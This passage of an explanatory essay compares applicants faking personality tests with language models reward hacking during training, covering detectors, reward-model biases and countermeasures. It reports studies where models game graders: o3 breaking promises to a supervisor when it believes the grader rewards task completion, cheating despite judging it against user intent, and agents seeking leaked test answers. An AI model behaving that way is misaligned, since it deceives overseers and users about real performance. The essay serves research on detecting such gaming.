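| Accuracy | A, B, C |
| Clarity | B, C, A |
| Brevity | C, A, B |

A then beats B in two thirds of comparisons, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these comparisons would give all three answers the same score, so the scores would not show the cycle. A policy trained only to beat its previous version could move from B to A, then to C and back to B, winning most comparisons at each step without improving. *Back to Blackwell* instead looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent. In this example, that policy would give each of the three answers a third of the time.

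A circle therefore shows that no single ranking describes the judge, but not that any particular verdict is wrong.

### Before training and during it

Developers can use consistency checks to audit a reward model before training. They may then choose another model, retrain the one they have or, if they use a judge, show it the answers in both orders. Norman and colleagues recommend swapping the order of the answers, repeating each judgement at least three times and using at least two different benchmarks.

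An audit covers only the changes the tester thought of. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures in the chess program when they searched for them deliberately instead of sampling positions at random. They also found that fixing one inconsistency may not fix others. One prompt cut serious inconsistencies between GPT-4's forecasts for opposite questions from 10.9% to 2.9%, but inconsistencies between its forecasts for paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. With 104 questions in the paraphrase test, this rise could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a general improvement.

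The other use is to flag suspicious answers during training, when the policy may already have found something to exploit. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make five versions of an answer with a different format and five with different wording. They then calculate

format drop / (format drop + wording drop)

where each drop is the original score minus the average score of the altered versions. Suppose an answer with bullet points scores 8.2. It averages 7.0 as plain paragraphs and 7.9 when reworded with the bullets kept. The drops are 1.2 and 0.3, which gives 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the method flags the answer.

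If wording has no effect on a reward model's scores, the wording drop is zero and even a tiny format drop gives a ratio of 1. The paraphrase penalty pushes reward models towards this behaviour, so the ratio and the penalty could work badly together.

Akter and colleagues combined the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings, and the other checks for invalid reasoning. People labelled about 205 of 1,200 examples as exploiting the judge. The combination caught about 161 of these and wrongly flagged about 56 others. It typically gave a warning three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. Removing the stress test lowered the F1 score only from 0.734 to 0.694.

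### A reward model that is consistently wrong

Suppose a reward model gives an answer one point for being correct and two for sounding confident, however the answer is worded or laid out.

| Answer | Original | Reworded | As a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Confident but wrong | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hedged but correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This model passes all four checks, and the paraphrase penalty adds nothing to its training loss, but it ranks a confident error above a cautious correct answer. If a policy has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p when it hedges and 2 + p when it sounds confident. Sounding confident therefore always has the higher expected reward, even when the policy is almost certainly wrong. Scales for inconsistent answering in personality tests similarly miss people whose faked answers are consistent.

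Real reward models have a milder form of this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with higher stated confidence, whether the answer was originally preferred or rejected.

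A tester could add a check for confidence, but would need to know which answers are correct, because sounding certain should raise the score of a correct answer and lower that of a wrong one. *One Bias After Another* reports a correction that reduced the bias in all the models tested. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation towards others.

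Akter and colleagues measured this limit with 150 examples of each of three exploits that do not depend on format. The table shows the share of examples each detector caught.

| Exploit | Stress test | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Confident made-up facts | 14% | 70% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistakes | 12% | 67% |
| Invented citations | 18% | 71% |
| Exploits that depend on format | 76% | 48% |

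The correlation detector does better on the first three because it compares the judge's ratings with people's, but it needs those human ratings and can work only if people notice the errors themselves.

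## Where the test and reward-model countermeasures correspond and where they differ

Each of the eight countermeasures depends on an assumption that can fail. Some change the questions or the scorer, some check for signs of distortion or correct for it, and warnings are meant to make people less willing to fake.

| Countermeasure | Acts on | Assumes that | Defeated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Format | The options look equally good to the test-taker | Knowing which traits the employer scores |
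| Lie scales | Detection, correction | High scores come from faking, not real virtue | Honest people with high scores; coaching |
| Warnings | Motive | People believe they will get caught | News that fakers go unpunished |
| Response times | Detection | Faking and honesty take different amounts of time | People who fake in different ways; rehearsal |
| Ensembles | The scorer | The members make different mistakes | Mistakes that all members share |
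| Uncertainty penalties | Correction | Overrated answers have uncertain scores | Shared mistakes; good but unusual answers |
| Adversarial training | The scorer | The search finds what a policy would find | Exploits that the search missed |
| Consistency checks | Detection, the scorer | The tester knows which changes should not matter | A scorer that is consistently wrong |

Researchers have seldom compared faking with reward hacking. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) comes closest. It compares coaching and social desirability on human tests with the optimisation of AI systems for benchmarks, and warns that a benchmark may end up measuring a system's familiarity with the benchmark's structure, but it does not compare the remedies. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares reward models with automatic measures of text quality, not with psychological tests. Bierson (2022), in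 *Ethics and Job Apps*, applies Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, to job applicants but not to AI training. Experiments like the one by Okada and colleagues give human questionnaires to language models but do not treat reward hacking as a kind of faking. The comparison below is therefore an inference from two separate bodies of research, not an established finding of either.

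### Cancelling what two options share

Forced choice and preference training both go back to the statistics of paired comparisons. Thurstone's model assumes that the difference between two options follows a bell curve, and the Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different curve. According to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), the two models give nearly identical estimates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places language-model training in the same tradition.

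The models of forced choice and preference training both use only the differences between options. A general wish to look good therefore cancels out in forced choice. In preference training, any amount added to the scores of all the answers to one prompt cancels out, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves. An answer that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another, just as ipsative scores do not show which of two people is more conscientious.

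This loss matters to an employer, who has to compare people, but hardly matters in training, because a policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt. Raters could link the scales by comparing answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that, under fairly broad assumptions, such comparisons also make the labels more accurate on average, because the two answers tend to differ more.

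Comparing two options does not cancel the differences between them. If one statement in a pair sounds better than the other, fakers will pick it. If raters prefer longer answers, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a preference dataset in which the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that learned only to favour the longer answer would score it log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32 points, higher. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, training would then multiply the probability of the longer answer relative to the shorter one by about 25, if the two were otherwise equal.

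The remedies are similar too. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) selects training pairs so that longer and shorter answers win at more similar rates, much as test designers pair statements that sound equally good. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests assigning answer templates at random, so that format varies independently of content.

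Matching on one feature leaves the others uncontrolled. Air Force recruits could still raise their achievement scores on matched pairs, and a policy trained on length-balanced data could still learn to sound confident. But applicants decide what to exaggerate when they see the job, whereas raters make their choices before training starts, so a developer can measure the raters' bias and balance the data. Matching may therefore work slightly better for reward models than its modest results on tests suggest.

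### Subtracting an indicator

A lie-scale correction and an uncertainty penalty both subtract a multiple of an indicator from a score, so each is useful only if it removes a larger fraction of the distortion than of the real differences. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly splits a reward into a true part and a spurious part, and gives an example in which training on the sum of the two lowers the share of acceptable answers.

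The two indicators go wrong for different reasons: a lie scale partly measures conscientiousness, and disagreement between reward models partly measures unfamiliarity.

Subtracting points for length is even closer to a lie-scale correction, because an answer may be long through padding or thoroughness. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly, so a fixed deduction per word would take too much off long answers. Overcorrection already seems to occur, since *One Bias After Another* reports that some leading reward models penalise verbosity instead of rewarding it.

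Correcting scores during training carries a further risk, because the policy trains on the corrected score and adapts to it. An employer applies a lie-scale correction after test-takers have answered, and they usually don't know the formula. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama policy for 600 steps, deducting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The deduction shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer open-ended factual questions less accurately. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so ordinary training had not caused the shift.

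The same work proves that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. To tell them apart, a developer has to optimise against the corrected reward and check the resulting answers for several biases. None of the 30 published methods reviewed there came with this evidence. Relying on the human research would make a developer too optimistic here, because an unsuitable lie scale makes little difference to a test's criterion validity, whereas an unsuitable reward correction can change how a policy behaves.

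### Replacing what people or policies have learned to exploit

Test designers can replace items after coaches have worked out the answers, and developers can retrain a reward model after finding an exploit. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula for what a shortcut costs. They study work tests on which candidates may use AI, but the formula suits any test item that people can pass in two ways. If F is the chance that a person succeeds through skill, and the shortcut works at a rate of c for everyone else, the chance of success is

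P = c + (1 − c)F

and the item keeps only a fraction 1 − c/P of the information it would otherwise give about the person's skill. With F = 0.5, a shortcut that works 20% of the time leaves 67% of the information, and one that works 80% of the time leaves 11%.

Peh and colleagues recommend estimating c for the strongest low-effort strategy rather than the most obvious one, and estimating it again whenever the item or the AI model changes. The same advice applies to adversarial training, where a weak search for exploits makes a defence look better than it is. Blocking one exploit can also lead a policy to use another. Rogero describes AI agents that lost access to one source of leaked test answers and looked for copies elsewhere.

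The two kinds of repair differ most in speed. A developer can search for exploits before any policy trains against the reward model, and two rounds of Adv-RM take only a few days on eight GPUs. Test designers have to try new items on people and may not learn of a weakness until coaches have spread it. Developers can therefore repair a reward model faster than the Army's slow move away from AIM's single form would suggest. But a policy can find new exploits just as quickly, so fast repairs don't guarantee that developers will fix weaknesses before a policy exploits them.

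### Looser matches

Ensembles have no close counterpart among the devices against faking, because a personality questionnaire has only one rater, the applicant. They are more like several examiners marking the same essay. Psychologists estimate how well such marks separate people with generalisability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. In a simple case, let v be the variance of the differences between people on which the raters agree, and e the variance of each rater's individual errors. The reliability of the average of n raters is then

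v / (v + e/n)

If the variance in essay quality (v) and the error variance of a single rater (e) are both 1, reliability is 0.50 with one rater and 0.83 with the average of five. But if all the raters overrate long essays, the reliability formula includes that shared error in v, and averaging doesn't remove it. Averaging the scores of a reward-model ensemble also leaves in the errors its members share.

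Stronger raters can't correct a bad list of criteria either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks a policy's progress with a panel of three leading models from different companies, all of which must agree that an answer meets a criterion. The panel and the training judge use the same criteria, so comparing their ratings reveals only the judge's errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a failure that such a panel could miss. After training, answers scored 5 points higher for covering required content but 28 points lower for appropriateness, which fell to less than half its original level. The same judge gave both scores. One answer about a baby with a fever was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

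Consistency checks on reward models resemble the MMPI-2 scales for careless answering, but they look for contradictions in the scorer's answers rather than the test-taker's. Response times correspond to TRACE, which also examines the test-taker, in this case the model.

Warnings against faking are meant to change the test-taker's motives. A reward model has no motives, so developers can only direct warnings at the policy, as Zhong and colleagues did with their instructions not to cheat.

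### Intention and selection by training

Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, treat faking as intentional and so distinct from sincere self-deception. They also count people as faking if they answer according to what the employer seems to want, without considering what is true of themselves. This kind of faking most resembles a policy's behaviour, but even these people choose to ignore the purpose of the test.

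Training can produce similar behaviour without such a choice. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained against a checklist increasingly stated that its answers met the criteria, even when the derivation or explanation was missing. An applicant who falsely marks 5 for "I always finish what I start" makes the same kind of unsupported claim. The researchers then had a judge quote supporting text before giving credit. An employer cannot do this with a questionnaire and would need other evidence, such as a reference or a sample of work.

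Some policies do seem to take the scorer's preferences into account. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader, the system that scores answers, rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

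| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader thus affected the later version much more than the earlier one. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the earlier version broke the promise much less often than before fine-tuning. This would not explain the gap between the copies, because both had read about the same two preferences, but in opposite arrangements.

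If a policy has merely drifted towards high scores, the evidence from human test-takers overstates how well warnings would work, because the policy has made no decision that a warning could deter. The evidence on coaching also overstates how easily such a policy would evade detection. A person who hears about a lie scale can avoid it at the first attempt, whereas the policy adapts to a detector only if the detector affects its training. A policy that has an internal representation of its grader may behave more like a coached applicant.

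A model may cheat even when it knows what users want. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten when asked whether one of its plans to cheat matched the user's intention. METR also paid people to do its tasks and get the best scores they could, and knew of only one who had cheated in the ways the models did. A few had cheated more simply, for example by starting the clock late. Many people hold back even when they would benefit from faking, so evidence from people will generally lead us to underestimate how far a policy will go to raise its reward.

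### One test or thousands of scored answers

Most applicants take a test once or a few times and never see how each answer affected their score. Tett and Simonet describe a study in which rejected applicants took the same personality test again six months later and barely improved. At the retailer, where a rumour about the scoring had spread, retest scores rose substantially. The two cases differ in other ways, but they suggest that retaking a test helps people little unless they learn what the scorer rewards.

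A policy gets that information throughout training. Even the short run in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* produced 25,600 scored answers, so an exploit that appeared in one answer per thousand would have occurred about 26 times. Each time it earned more reward than the alternatives, training would have made it more likely. Feedback can encourage cheating even without further training. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several times and told them which tests had failed, the average success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, while cheating on impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Results from a single sitting therefore overestimate how long a countermeasure will last.

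Repeated scoring also lets developers notice problems early. *Rubric Dropout* tested the policy on unfamiliar tasks every 20 steps, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracked the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger one rejected. A developer who sees this share grow can stop training or return to an earlier version. Employers rarely have a trusted second measure of each applicant and cannot undo coaching, so monitoring can achieve more for developers than employers' experience suggests.

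### Many people to rank or one policy to train

An employer who hires the ten highest scorers would hire the same people if every score doubled. In training, however, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rewards means that training multiplies the odds of an answer over a rival that originally scored one point lower by about 55, instead of 7.4. Two reward models that rank every answer identically can therefore produce different policies.

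*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that training also depends on how far apart the reward model scores the answers a particular policy is likely to write. A reward model may rank answers well across a wide range of quality but give nearly equal scores to one policy's answers. In *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks in 41% of cases after 600 training steps, so the checklist score no longer separated the policy's better answers from its worse ones. For both reasons, a correlation like those in hiring research overstates how useful a score will be in training.

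False alarms matter less in training than in testing people. The halfway cut-off in the lie-scale example flagged more than a quarter of honest applicants, and rejecting them on that basis would be unacceptable. A developer who discarded the same share of good answers would waste some computing time but treat nobody unfairly. Imperfect detectors are therefore more useful in training than the human evidence suggests, provided that the discarded answers are of many kinds. If they were mostly unusual ones, the policy would learn to avoid unusual answers.

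### Knowing how the scorer works

Many applicants misunderstand how personality tests are scored. In earlier interviews, some thought employers might prefer middle ratings because extreme ones could suggest obstinacy. König, Jansen and Lüscher Mathieu (2017), in *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?*, tested whether a short explanation of the scoring would increase faking.

The researchers asked 187 Swiss management assistants to take a test as if they were applying for a job that called for all five broad traits. Everyone read that "strongly agree" is the best answer to a statement about a desirable trait. A randomly chosen half also read that testers simply average the answers for each trait, while the others read about unrelated topics such as online testing. The best 5% were offered 50 Swiss francs. Half an hour later, everyone took the same test again, this time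 answering honestly, so that the researchers could adjust for these scores.

| Trait | Extra faking in the informed group (d) | Reached the maximum score, informed | Reached the maximum score, uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.48 | 12.9% | 2.1% |
| Extraversion | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0% | 0% |
| Emotional stability | 0.15 | 3.2% | 0% |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0% | 0% |

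The first three differences were statistically significant, though the difference in agreeableness would not have been under the more common two-sided test. Changing two paragraphs affected conscientiousness scores about as much as longer coaching had in earlier studies. The experiment may understate the value of knowing the scoring, since both groups had learned which answer was best. But few informed participants reached the maximum score, so something besides ignorance of the scoring also limited their faking. Participants also had no real job at stake, and the experiment did not test whether the extra faking made the scores less predictive.

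Access to the scorer seems to matter for language models too. METR found that o3 reward hacked more than 43 times as often on a set of tasks where it could see the entire scoring function as on another set of tasks. METR notes that the first set was also harder and used different supporting software, so access may explain only part of the difference. Cheating nearly disappeared when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, which is clearer evidence because the tasks stayed the same.

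Knowing the criteria helps less when the score is hard to raise dishonestly. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (*GRACE-DS*, 2026) told AI agents working on data-science tasks to maximise their reward, which normally averaged about 0.60. The reward rose by only 0.014 when the agents knew the criteria and by 0.003 when they did not, while the quality of their work on a hidden final test fell by 0.039 and 0.050 respectively. These agents had to write working programs, and software checked the results, whereas a person who knows how a questionnaire is scored can gain points by marking a different box.

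Secrecy gives a reward model little protection during training, because every reward reveals something about what it scores highly. A policy can learn to exploit a bias toward long or confident answers without seeing the reward model's parameters. Research on applicants who don't know how a test is scored therefore overstates how well secrecy protects the reward model that trains a policy. It is more relevant to a second scorer that developers keep out of training and use only to check progress. That scorer stays useful for longer if developers don't repeatedly use its scores to choose between policies, because repeated selection would favour policies that happen to exploit its mistakes.
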